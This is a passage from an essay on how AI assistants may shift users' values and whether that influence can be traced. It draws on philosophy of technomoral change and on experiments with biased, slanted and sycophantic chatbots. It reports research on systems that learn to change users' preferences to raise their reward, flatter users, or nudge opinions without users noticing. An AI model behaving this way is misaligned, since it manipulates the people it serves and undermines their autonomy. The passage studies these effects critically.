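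Companies also appeal to trade secrets, which *Data Privacy, Human Rights, and Algorithmic Opacity* lists among the obstacles to overseeing AI. Tech Policy Press' *Democracy in the Dark* argues that developers could publish something like a nutrition label, with details of a model's construction, training data and dangers, and still keep much of their code private. Such a label would do little to help trace influence, though. The logs that would help are also commercially valuable, because a rival could use millions of a model's replies to train an imitation. Under Article 40, a company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets, but it has to suggest another way of providing the data. That compromise seems reasonable, and it is hard to see why a trade secret should prevent a vetted researcher from learning the result of a trial on users' well-being.

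As supporters of interpretability point out, even complete logs would not explain why a model wrote what it did, but researchers don't need that explanation to find out how a reply affected the reader. A bigger problem is that logs don't show what would have happened without the conversation. If the nurse asked more questions about pay after the Bristol conversation, she might have done so anyway. Rizoiu makes the same point about social media, where people drawn to fringe content seek out others like themselves, so observation alone proves little.

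Internal trials avoid this problem because the company assigns the versions at random. But they can show only what the company measured, and its servers record what people click and type, not what they believe. The academics who worked with Meta had to question participants as well as track their feeds. For the same reason, the full results of OpenAI's A/B test of the flattering GPT-4o would probably not show what the flattery led people to do.

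## The view that values change together with the technology

Suppose these obstacles were gone: engineers could read the nurse's assistant completely, she had handed over five years of chat logs, and a large trial had shown that using it leads people in her position to rank pay above living near family. It would still be unclear whether the assistant had spoiled her values or helped her outgrow them. Before she left Leeds, she would have called her present priorities selfish, but now, in Bristol, she thinks she used to mistake guilt for love. The logs contain both opinions, but they can't show which one should count.

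Philosophers who study technomoral change, the change in moral beliefs and practices that technology causes, think this problem extends well beyond one nurse. If her colleagues, her friends and the researchers who study her also use AI assistants, their standards may have moved in the same direction as hers.

Researchers can also miss a change in values when the standard they measure it by changes too. De Boer and Kudina (2022) point out in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* that a considerate host in the 1960s might have offered a guest a cigarette, which might now seem inappropriate. A survey that asked hosts in both periods how much they valued caring for their guests could get the same answers, even though the hosts would approve of different acts. The nurse might likewise rate "caring for my family" at 9 out of 10 before and after the move, but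 mean Sunday lunch the first time and a monthly bank transfer the second. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking about particular acts, if they think of the right ones.

Someone who believes in fixed moral truths may object that the real standard has not changed. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra, 2023) allows for this, because it covers changes in what people believe to be good and right and takes no position on whether moral truth itself changes. But even if there is a fixed standard, people have to find it with their own judgement, which the technology may already have affected.

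### How tools shape what people see

The philosopher Don Ihde described four ways technology comes between people and the world. A device can extend someone's body, change how they interpret things, seem like another being they deal with, or fade into the background. An AI assistant might do all four in an evening. A nurse might dictate a message through it, read its summary of a contract and thank it for its advice, without ever thinking about the software that chose which job adverts she saw.

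Peter-Paul Verbeek applied this idea to morality. He calls technologies "mediators" because they help shape both the person who judges and the situation she is judging. His best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which shows the foetus as a separate being and measures signs of its health, such as the thickness of the fold at the back of the neck. Verbeek argues that this turns the foetus into a possible patient and, where abortion is available, makes expecting a child partly a matter of choosing whether to have it. The parents face a new decision and see it in medical terms, even though nobody has given them a moral argument.

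Something similar might happen if the assistant set out the nurse's decision as a table, with rows for salary, rent, promotion and travel time. Her parents might appear as "distance from support network: 200 miles". Even if the table were accurate and free of flattery, a salary is easier to put in a table than a habit of dropping in on her parents for tea. After a few years of such tables, she might come to take the things that fit in them more seriously than the things that don't. An engineer who could read the model would learn how it chose the rows, but would still have to work out which rows a sensible person would want.

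In *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, Kudina (2023) describes morality as a continuing effort to make sense of things, in which values develop together with people, their technology and their culture. Research on mediation usually looks at one person using one device, while research on technomoral change follows institutions and norms over years. De Boer and Kudina treat the individual and social changes as parts of the same process, since small reinterpretations by individuals can add up to a new norm.

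People who use a tool well also stop paying attention to it. Andrada, Clowes and Smart point out in *Varieties of Transparency* that "transparent" has two almost opposite meanings. People who call for transparent AI want to see *into* a system. Philosophers of technology also call a tool transparent when a skilled user sees *through* it, as when a driver using Google Maps pays attention to the road and not the app. Designers usually aim for this second kind. The two kinds of transparency can conflict. A driver who stopped to think about the routing algorithm at a junction would be dangerous, though she could safely examine it before setting off.

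Andrada and colleagues use the term "transformational opacity" for hidden changes in the user, such as changes in someone's ability to find her way after years of using satellite navigation. A company could publish a complete explanation of its model without reducing this kind of opacity.

### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra divide the effects of technology on morality into three domains: how people make decisions, relate to one another, and perceive situations. They identify six mechanisms across these domains.

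Two of the mechanisms concern decisions. Technology can add options. Mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a body functioning after the brain had stopped. Doctors then had to ask whether they could do this to preserve organs for donation, and the debate led to a new definition of death. Language models can now write condolence letters for people, who have to decide whether using one is thoughtful or insulting. Technology can also change how risky or difficult an option is. Effective contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, which weakened the taboo against it. Danaher and Sætra think that realistic fake videos make the truth harder to obtain. People might settle for reassurance, or they might value truth more because it has become scarce. So even someone who has identified the mechanism may not be able to predict whether a value will strengthen or weaken.

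Technology can change relationships by providing new partners, changing what people expect of each other, and shifting the balance of power. Companion chatbots are an example of new partners. Danaher has argued that relationships with machines can have real value, while Sætra thinks that loving a robot would be a deficient kind of love, based on control and convenience. Diagnostic software can change what doctors and patients expect of each other. De Boer and Kudina argue that doctors who use it take on a duty to understand and justify its suggestions, and that patients may have to speak up about parts of their illness that are missing from the data. The balance of power can shift when governments rely on AI software that private companies own, as they now often do.

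The sixth mechanism changes perception, through new information or metaphors. Sætra calls the habit of seeing human beings as robot-like "robotomorphy", and he thinks it may spread as robots become common models for human behaviour. Someone who regards hesitation as a processing error may be more willing to let an algorithm decide for her.

These effects can spread to questions that nobody connected with the technology. After contraception had weakened the taboo on sex outside marriage, some unmarried couples had children because they used no contraception or it failed. According to one economic analysis that Danaher and Sætra discuss, this made births outside marriage more common and so reduced their stigma. A study of attitudes to contraception alone would not have revealed this effect. An AI assistant that gives career advice might also indirectly change what people think adult children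 owe their ageing parents.

In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) require technomoral change to be systematic, to appear across a wide population, and to show in how people use moral language and feel emotions such as guilt and pride. One nurse's new priorities would not qualify. If nurses throughout the hospital began to praise colleagues who moved away and to feel ashamed of staying, that would come closer to meeting these criteria. People do not all have to change together, however. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* emphasises individual uncertainty and the possibility that a society will split between incompatible sets of values, which would leave no single new standard to judge by.

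### Concepts as mediators

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that AI is special, because concepts mediate too. People consider a job offer using ideas such as "career", "duty" and "burnout". If the nurse learned about burnout at a staff training day, she may now see her tiredness as a symptom rather than a personal failing, without any machine being involved. The ultrasound example also partly supports the sceptic. Danaher and Sætra note that the images probably strengthened the convictions of people who already thought the foetus deserved moral protection, and may have affected others quite differently, so the effect depended on prior belief as well as the picture.

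So the nurse has no unmediated judgement to return to, and "AI shaped her values" is not a criticism by itself. But the influence is no easier to trace, because the same table of pros and cons may change two nurses with different concepts in opposite ways. In practice, assistants also differ from concepts such as burnout, which nobody owns and which people have argued about in public for decades. A company can alter an assistant for millions of people in a few days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and each of them sees the result in a private conversation.

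### Explainability as a new value

The demand for explainable AI may be an example of technomoral change. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) builds on the philosopher John Dewey, who treated values as tools that people carry over from earlier judgements and test in new situations. A technology can create a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say why. People then try to identify the problem, use their existing values to look for a response, and sometimes revise those values.

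A technology may stretch a value to cover a new situation without changing its general meaning. When people began to wear Google Glass, which had a built-in camera, others felt uneasy around them at dinner even when it wasn't recording, and they extended the idea of privacy to cover this. In other cases the change lasts. The early internet favoured storing everything for ever, until people began to suffer for it, including a teacher who lost a job over an old photo with alcohol bottles. Court cases against Google around 2014 helped to establish a "right to be forgotten". Occasionally a value appears with no real predecessor, as sustainability did from about the 1980s.

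*Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel's (2022) own summary of the work, gives explainability as another example of a new value, which people articulated in response to opaque machine learning. De Boer and Kudina describe how it then entered early European and Chinese initiatives on AI ethics as a formal principle. Van de Poel at one point calls explainability only "(somewhat) new", and it may be an old expectation that people have extended to machines. People expected doctors to be able to retrace their reasoning long before diagnostic software existed.

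On either account, opacity seems to be a problem partly because people have come to expect explanations, and they could stop expecting them. If assistants mostly give good advice, the next generation of nurses may find it odd to ask why, just as few drivers ask how their phone chose a route. If an auditor in 2040 finds that users are happy with the explanations they receive, the explanations may have improved, or users may have come to expect less from them.

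### A model in which rewards can change

Computer scientists have put a similar argument into mathematics. They usually describe what a person wants with a fixed reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and train a system to make the total as high as possible. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, allow the rule to change. At time $t$, the world is in state $s_t$ and the person is in a "cognitive state" $\theta_t$, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system takes an action $a_t$, which can affect both:

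$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of each possible next state of the world and of the person. A system influences her if the probable course of her $\theta$ differs from what it would have been had the system done nothing. Researchers could therefore establish that a system had influenced someone without deciding whether the influence was good. This makes the moving standard a much smaller obstacle to tracing influence than to judging whether the system has served the person well.

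Suppose a news app can show a user either serious news or clickbait in each of three periods. Under her original values, serious news is worth 5 per period and clickbait 1. If the app shows her clickbait in the first period, her values change before the second, so that serious news is worth 3 to her and clickbait 9.

| Values used to judge | Always serious news | Always clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| The values she holds at the time | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 9 + 9 = 19 |
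| Her original values | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Her changed values | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 |

There is no missing information here, yet the right choice still depends on which row the developers use.

An app that learns to maximise total clicks comes close to using the values held at the time, because it counts each click when the user makes it. It would accept a bad first period to get more clicks in the next two. With only one period, serious news would get more clicks, by 5 to 1, and with two periods the totals would tie at 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two sets of values and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, as 9 is higher than 5 in the example, a system that maximises total reward will have an incentive to cause the change, provided it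 plans far enough ahead.

Developers can't simply solve this by making systems short-sighted. In another clickbait example from the same paper, users enjoy clickbait at first and then lose faith in the recommendations. A short-sighted system would keep showing them clickbait, while one that planned ahead would not.

Relying on the original values would protect this user, but it could also stop people from growing. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences while he still approved of unhealthy ways of thinking, and so keeps encouraging them. Relying on original values can even require changing a person in a way they will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if an assistant helped him become one, he would dislike the life and wish it hadn't.

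Developers might instead ask people to judge at the end. The clickbait path would then score 27 and the news path 15, because a user who saw only serious news would finish with her original values. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery and leaving out inconvenient information.

They compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each. The most cautious allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction under every set of values the person could come to hold. What this permits depends on what the user would do if the system did nothing. If she would otherwise read a serious newspaper, even one period of clickbait would lower the total under her original values, so the app could show her only what she would have read anyway. If she would otherwise read nothing, and this is worth 0,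 both columns in the table are acceptable and neither is better under both sets of values.

The same numbers could also describe either corruption or education. If the serious news were replaced with sitcoms and the clickbait with opera, many people would want the app to make the change. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make an influence look desirable. This is probably the best argument for the view that values change together with the technology, because it applies even to someone who knows everything about the user's preferences. The examples are deliberately simple and prove only that each objective can fail, not how often such conflicts occur.

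### The incentive to change users

Whether a real system would take the clickbait path depends partly on how it is trained. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users more predictable, for example by changing what they like or driving away people whose tastes are hard to guess.

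An incentive to change users is *present* if changing them would improve the system's score. It is *hidden* if the training method would not lead the system to act on it, even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if the method would. A system that acts on the incentive *pursues* it.

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test of this. A program has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other will always be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a program that always guesses zero has an average squared error of 2 per round. One that keeps guessing just over 0.5 for one number adds about 0.25 to its error on that number but removes all the error on the other, so its total falls to about 1.25.

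Ordinary training, which corrects the error in the current round, produced the intended guesses. The researchers then kept the same scoring but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with altered copies of the best. This could produce high rates of cheating, because any learner that had made its own future rounds easier would score better when the learners were compared.

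They found the same pattern in a simulated news service, where recommenders with this extra training changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. The simulation assumes that content changes users, so the result shows what a training method can exploit, not how easily real readers change. They also tried moving learners between groups of users so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

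An engineer who inspected one of these recommenders might find nothing except accurate predictions. The cause of the change in users' preferences would lie in how the developers had chosen between recommenders, and the better scores would look like ordinary progress. Krueger and colleagues would remove the incentive to change people's preferences without adding one to preserve them, so that users could still change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

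### Tests of legitimate change

Making an exception for good arguments assumes that only some ways of changing people are acceptable. One proposed test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI can disempower its users, applies a version of this test to real conversations. Its criteria count a change as genuine moral learning if the user has thought about the AI's perspective and feels that her new view is authentically her own.

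The nurse would probably pass this test, but so might Alice, another character from Carroll and colleagues. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that users are more satisfied when it soothes their worries than when it nags them, so it soothes hers. She ends up eating badly but feels content and approves of what the assistant did, although her earlier self would have been horrified. The more thoroughly a system changes someone's values, the more likely she is to endorse the result, which makes the test less reliable as the system's influence grows.

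*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) therefore recommends further safeguards as AI gains more power over preferences. It says that people should know about the influence and be able to contest and reverse it, and that their well-being should be measured independently. These safeguards would help someone who had begun to doubt the change. Alice has no doubts, so she would not use her right to reverse it. An independent measure might show that her health had suffered, but somebody would still have to decide how much that mattered compared with her contentment.

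Informed consent moves the decision to the beginning, when the person still has her original values. But Alice gave clear instructions at the beginning and later wanted to withdraw them, and consent doesn't settle whether the assistant should obey the earlier Alice or the later one. Informing people properly is also hard. A developer could warn the nurse that talking to language models can temporarily shift people's priorities towards a personal focus, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports, but could not tell her what she would care about in five years. Consent is also not always necessary. Children don't consent to their upbringing, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites moral education and public-health work against smoking as cases where institutions deliberately shape preferences and regard this as legitimate.

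A third proposal is that influence should work through reasons a person can weigh for herself, rather than bypass them. This rules out flattery and allows evidence, but it also rules out some acceptable kinds of influence. *Constructive Alignment* cites Aristotle's argument that moral education should shape desire through habit, and a child who learns to share by having to share has not weighed an argument. The test also allows misleading influence, since an assistant could give the nurse ten true reasons to move and omit the two best reasons to stay. The persuasive models that Hackenburg and colleagues studied also offered reasons, many of them inaccurate. Ultrasound neither bypasses parents' reasons nor works through them, because it changes what parents see as a reason.

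Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. The tests may likewise be useful as informal warning signs. Suppose the nurse learned that her assistant had praised the move only because she sounded keen. She might still be glad she went, but she would have good reason to think again about why.

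## Whether people notice that AI has changed their judgement

The nurse in Leeds might know how her assistant influenced her. If she could say "I was going to stay until it praised the move", a researcher could trace much of the influence by asking her. Questionnaires could then replace many trials and make company logs less important. If she can't tell, researchers need trials or records to find the influence at all. It also becomes harder to rely on people approving of a change on reflection, because the nurse can't reflect on an influence she doesn't know about.

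A nurse who reads a slanted AI reply about a job in Bristol could fail to notice its influence in several ways. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of the thing that influenced them, of their own response, or of the connection between the two. The nurse might not see that the reply was slanted. She might not realise that she is keener on Bristol than she was on Monday. Or she might notice both and put the change down to the salary. Most experiments on AI cover only one or two of these possibilities, so "participants were unaware" can mean quite different things.

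### A bias learned from an AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people, mostly on judgements simple enough to score as right or wrong. In one task, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. This bias shrank with practice.

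The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65% of new sets as sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the earlier bias came from the human answers.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent as well as biased. Suppose 53% of the answers were "sad" and the faces did not help predict which ones. A network that answered "sad" at random 53% of the time would match about 50.2% of the answers (0.53² + 0.47²), while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Glickman and Sharot tested this with random labels that were biased towards "sad" by three percentage points, and the network classified every set of faces as sad. When they added the same bias to otherwise correct labels, the network's bias stayed at three points.

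Next, 50 new people did the task alone and, after some practice, showed no overall bias. They then judged 300 more sets. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. They presumably knew about this influence, since they had to click a button to switch.

But their *first* answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set, changed as well. In the last 50 sets, they called 61% sad, about three-quarters of the way from their starting rate to the network's. For one person, this is about five more "sad" answers than in the first 50 sets. Few people are likely to have noticed that without keeping count.

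Other groups saw answers from people instead of the network, or saw one kind of answer with the label of the other:

| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "Sad" answers, first block | "Sad" answers, last block | Switched after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% | 32.7% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% | 16.8% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% | 31.8% |
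| People | A person | No significant change (average 51.5%) | | 11.3% |

The human partners called only about 55% of sets sad, so the top and bottom rows compare partners with different levels of bias. The middle rows are more informative, and show that both the network's stronger bias and the belief that an AI had given the answers made people more biased over time. Whether the partner was labelled as an AI or a person mattered most when people deliberately switched their answers, as they deferred to a supposed AI two or three times as often as to a supposed person.

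Glickman and Sharot asked about awareness only in a different task, in which 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. They worked with three simple algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one overestimated by 25 points on average, and one was erratic but unbiased. Each time, participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they could not copy it.

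The slanted algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points from their level before they had used any algorithm, or roughly a twelfth of the algorithm's error. In a follow-up, the estimates of 50 people who used only that algorithm, for five blocks, moved by about 5 points. The correct algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in a similar follow-up. People seem to have learned from both algorithms in much the same way, so an influence that someone hasn't noticed may still be good for them.

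At the end of the experiment, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much each algorithm had influenced them. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the slanted one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had been equally influential, and conclude that people underestimated the slanted algorithm's influence.

That calculation is unreliable. A gain in accuracy and a gain in bias are different quantities, so the researchers had to standardise them. One method divides the change in bias by people's starting bias, which averaged only 0.6 points, and dividing by numbers close to zero gives erratic results. The other compares each person's scores across the three algorithms, so it shows which algorithm affected that person most but not by how much. There is also no way to tell whether a rating of 3 out of 7 is too low for a shift of 2 points.

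Comparing the slanted and erratic algorithms in the same data gives more convincing evidence. The slanted algorithm shifted people's estimates to the right and the erratic one did not, yet people's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. This suggests that they couldn't tell which algorithm had biased them, though the evidence is limited to 120 people answering one question per algorithm.

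Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed White men. Fifty people looked at these pictures for 1.5 seconds at a time. They picked a White man as the most likely financial manager in 32% of line-ups before seeing the pictures and in 38% afterwards. The share did not rise among 50 others who looked at abstract patterns instead. The researchers did not ask people in this experiment whether they had noticed any effect, and they leave open how long any of these biases last.

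### Writing with slanted suggestions

People make perceptual judgements about things like faces and dots quickly, and may never think about them again. One might expect people to watch their political opinions more closely.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others wrote with an assistant based on the language model GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue for one side when suggesting how to continue a sentence. Afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

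Few people reported a slant. Those who disagreed with the assistant were more likely to notice the slant but less likely to think it had affected them. Among this group, 30% denied that the assistant's suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with only 10% of those who already agreed with it. About 20% of those who disagreed said the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking and argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

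Both questions are ambiguous. Someone might call a one-sided suggestion "balanced and reasonable" because it is reasonable, and "inspired" could mean that the assistant had supplied a good phrase. The researchers waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the task, to avoid making them commit to a position beforehand. But the assistant had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, which makes it less reliable to sort people by whether they agreed with the assistant. Some people seem to have changed their minds and then remembered having held the new opinion all along.

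*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that using an assistant that favoured the tests moved people's opinions towards that view by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who never accepted a suggestion.

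A third group read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, and their opinions changed less than those of the people who wrote with the assistant. New information therefore can't be the whole explanation. Something about seeing the arguments while composing a sentence seems to matter, although the two groups also saw them at different times and in different forms.

In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This let the researchers compare later opinions with earlier answers instead of relying on people's memory. The opinions of people who used the assistant moved towards the view it suggested, while the control group's did not. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social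 issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth Amendment.

That sentence clearly takes a side, but about three-quarters of the people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments. "Reasonable and balanced" is as ambiguous as it was in 2023, so the three-quarters figure probably overstates how many people missed the slant. The denials of influence are harder to explain away, because opinions had moved on average. Still, the researchers can't show that any particular person's denial was wrong, since some people's opinions may not have moved.

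The researchers also told some participants about the slant before they wrote, and others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that this surprised the team, because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation.

The experiments were not designed to show why the warnings failed. Williams-Ceci suggests three ways in which writing might change an opinion:

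- People may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written, to avoid the discomfort of contradicting themselves.
- They may work out what they think partly by looking at what they wrote.
- The suggested arguments may simply be the easiest ones to remember when the survey asks for an opinion.

On any of these accounts, a warning about the assistant might come too late or concern the wrong thing. Suppose the nurse uses a slanted assistant to write to her parents about the move. A warning that the suggestions favoured Bristol would not remove the arguments from her letter or her memory. She also wouldn't know how far her opinion had shifted, so she couldn't tell how much to correct it. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better beside each suggestion as it appears. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) say in *Reactive Writers* that researchers still know too little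 about how writing with AI changes the way people work through ideas.

### Moral advice

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found a better way to ask about influence in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*. In December 2022, they asked ChatGPT several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. They then showed each participant one of these answers and a dilemma about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, someone can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, someone can stop it by pushing a large stranger off a bridge.

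The advice affected judgements in both versions and reversed the majority view in the bridge version. When asked afterwards, 80% of people said they would have made the same judgement without the advice.

Some participants may have been right about what they would have thought without the advice. But because the researchers had assigned the advice at random, they could check the answers as a group. If participants could discount the effect of the advice, their answers should have been the same on average whether they had read arguments for or against the sacrifice. But among those who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, the answers differed between the two groups about as much as their actual judgements did. They had adopted the position they were given and believed they already held it.

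This is stronger evidence than a rating from 1 to 7, but it has weaknesses. The researchers recruited 1,851 people and, as planned, analysed only the 767 who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. If people were more likely to remember advice they agreed with, the remaining groups would have differed from the start. People had also just given a judgement, so they may have wanted to look consistent.

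The original study also had no group without advice, so nobody knows what its participants would have said on their own. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, a follow-up with Japanese participants, included such a group. It reports that the advice changed judgements about the switch dilemma, where people without advice were roughly evenly split, but not about the bridge dilemma, where most were against pushing.

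### Flattery that seems objective

Many people ask a chatbot who was right in an argument. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

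The paper, published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 people. A 2025 version by Cheng and colleagues describes two of them in detail. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right. They were also 0.49 points less willing to make amends, for example by apologising.

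In the other experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict that someone else had described online and read a single reply. The differences were larger, at 2.07 points for how much they felt in the right and 1.34 for their willingness to make amends. People's views may be easier to change when the conflict isn't their own.

In both experiments, people rated the flattering version's replies 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When they described it in their own words, some called it "objective" or "fair", about as often as people who had talked to the critical version. This is indirect evidence that they missed the slant, because people who were good at detecting bias would be unlikely to describe two chatbots with opposite instructions as equally objective.

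The comparison does not show how much of the difference flattery caused. The other version had instructions to disapprove, so part of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. A neutral version would have separated the two effects. The researchers also asked about trust, quality and future use, but the measures they list do not include asking participants whether the conversation had changed their view. Some participants may have known that the chatbot had made them feel better about themselves.

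Myra Cheng makes a stronger claim in The News International's *Are sycophantic AI chatbots making people less kind?*, which quotes her as saying that most people are influenced even when they believe they "won't fall for it". The 2025 version shows that the effect was much the same whatever people's general attitude to AI. But people can dislike AI without believing they are immune to it, so testing Cheng's claim properly would require asking them beforehand how well they expect to resist its influence.

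### Whether unawareness is special to AI

Nisbett and Wilson reached their conclusions 45 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the abstract quoted in *The limits of introspection*, people who explain their own responses do not do so "on the basis of any true introspection" but rely on theories they already hold about cause and effect. A shopper who believes she chooses clothes for their quality will say she chose a jumper for its quality, whatever the real reason.

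This could explain several of the results. Participants in the dot task may have assumed that a bad adviser can't have influenced them much, and so given the slanted algorithm a low rating. In the trolley experiment, 80% of participants thought they would have judged the same way without advice, but only 67% thought other participants would have, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. Their answers seem to reflect a flattering view of themselves. If so, someone who says "the assistant didn't change my mind" is mainly reporting her beliefs about assistants or about her own independence.

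Other psychologists thought Nisbett and Wilson had gone too far. They objected that the two had never clearly defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting experiments used the wrong statistical tests. They proposed asking *when* people have access to the causes of their judgements, which seems a better question for AI too. The nurse might know which sentence persuaded her to apply for a job without realising that a year of tables had made her think more about salary.

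Krügel and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between AI and human influence. They gave some participants the same ChatGPT answers but told them that the answers came from a "moral advisor". In the switch dilemma, people were no better at discounting the supposed advisor's influence than ChatGPT's, but in the bridge dilemma, they did partly discount the advisor's. A difference in one of two dilemmas is not enough to show that people are worse at noticing AI influence than human influence, or that they notice human influence well.

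AI does make the slant harder to see. Each participant in the trolley experiment read one confident answer, with no sign that ChatGPT had given other people the opposite one. The nurse may have learned over 20 years that her sister always tells people to take the money. She can't learn an assistant's tendencies in the same way, because she never sees the advice it gives to strangers. Even if introspection showed her exactly how the reply had affected her, she still wouldn't know that the assistant would have been just as encouraging about staying in Leeds.

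### A better measurement

None of these experiments compares what people say about the influence with its actual size, on the same scale. Researchers could do this by adding a question to an ordinary trial. They would randomly give some people an assistant, ask everyone for an opinion, and then ask the people with the assistant what they would have thought without it. The share of the influence that people noticed, as a group, would be

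$$\frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{R}_{\text{AI}}}{\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}}$ and $\bar{Y}_{\text{none}}$ are the average opinions with and without the assistant, and $\bar{R}_{\text{AI}}$ is the average opinion that people with the assistant say they would have held without it. Suppose nurses with an assistant rate their support for moving at 7 out of 10, nurses without one rate theirs at 5, and the first group say they would have given 6.5 without the assistant. The assistant's influence is 2 points, and the nurses have noticed 0.5 of that, or a quarter.

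The average reported influence can happen to be accurate even when individual reports are wrong, if some people exaggerate the influence and others deny it. The researchers would therefore want to know whether the people who report more influence are the ones whose opinions moved more. One decision per person isn't enough to test this, but each participant could write about a dozen issues, with a slanted assistant for six of them chosen at random. If the researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, they could roughly estimate how far the assistant had moved each person. Some of the other six issues should come with a neutral assistant, to identify people who report being influenced whenever they have used AI.

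Researchers should ask participants separately whether the AI's suggestions were slanted, whether their own opinion changed, and whether the AI caused the change. "Did the suggestions favour one side?" is clearer than asking whether the suggestions were reasonable and balanced. Participants could also try to recall their earlier opinion, which the researchers would have on file, and earn a small bonus for accuracy so that they have less reason to protect their pride.

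Strangers could then read the transcripts and guess how far each participant's judgement had moved. If their guesses were as accurate as the participants' own reports, those reports would probably rest on the kind of general theory that Nisbett and Wilson described, and asking users would add little to reading their logs. If the participants did clearly better, they would know something about the influence that isn't in the transcript, and asking the nurse would be worthwhile.

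## Whether explanations help users see the influence

If people can't see an AI system's influence for themselves, the obvious remedy is to explain it to them. The developer of the nurse's assistant could add three kinds of information to a reply that recommends Bristol:

- the model's own reasons, such as "the pay and prospects are better there"
- a technical account of what drove the output, such as "your enthusiastic tone made this recommendation more likely"
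- a label stating that an AI system wrote the reply

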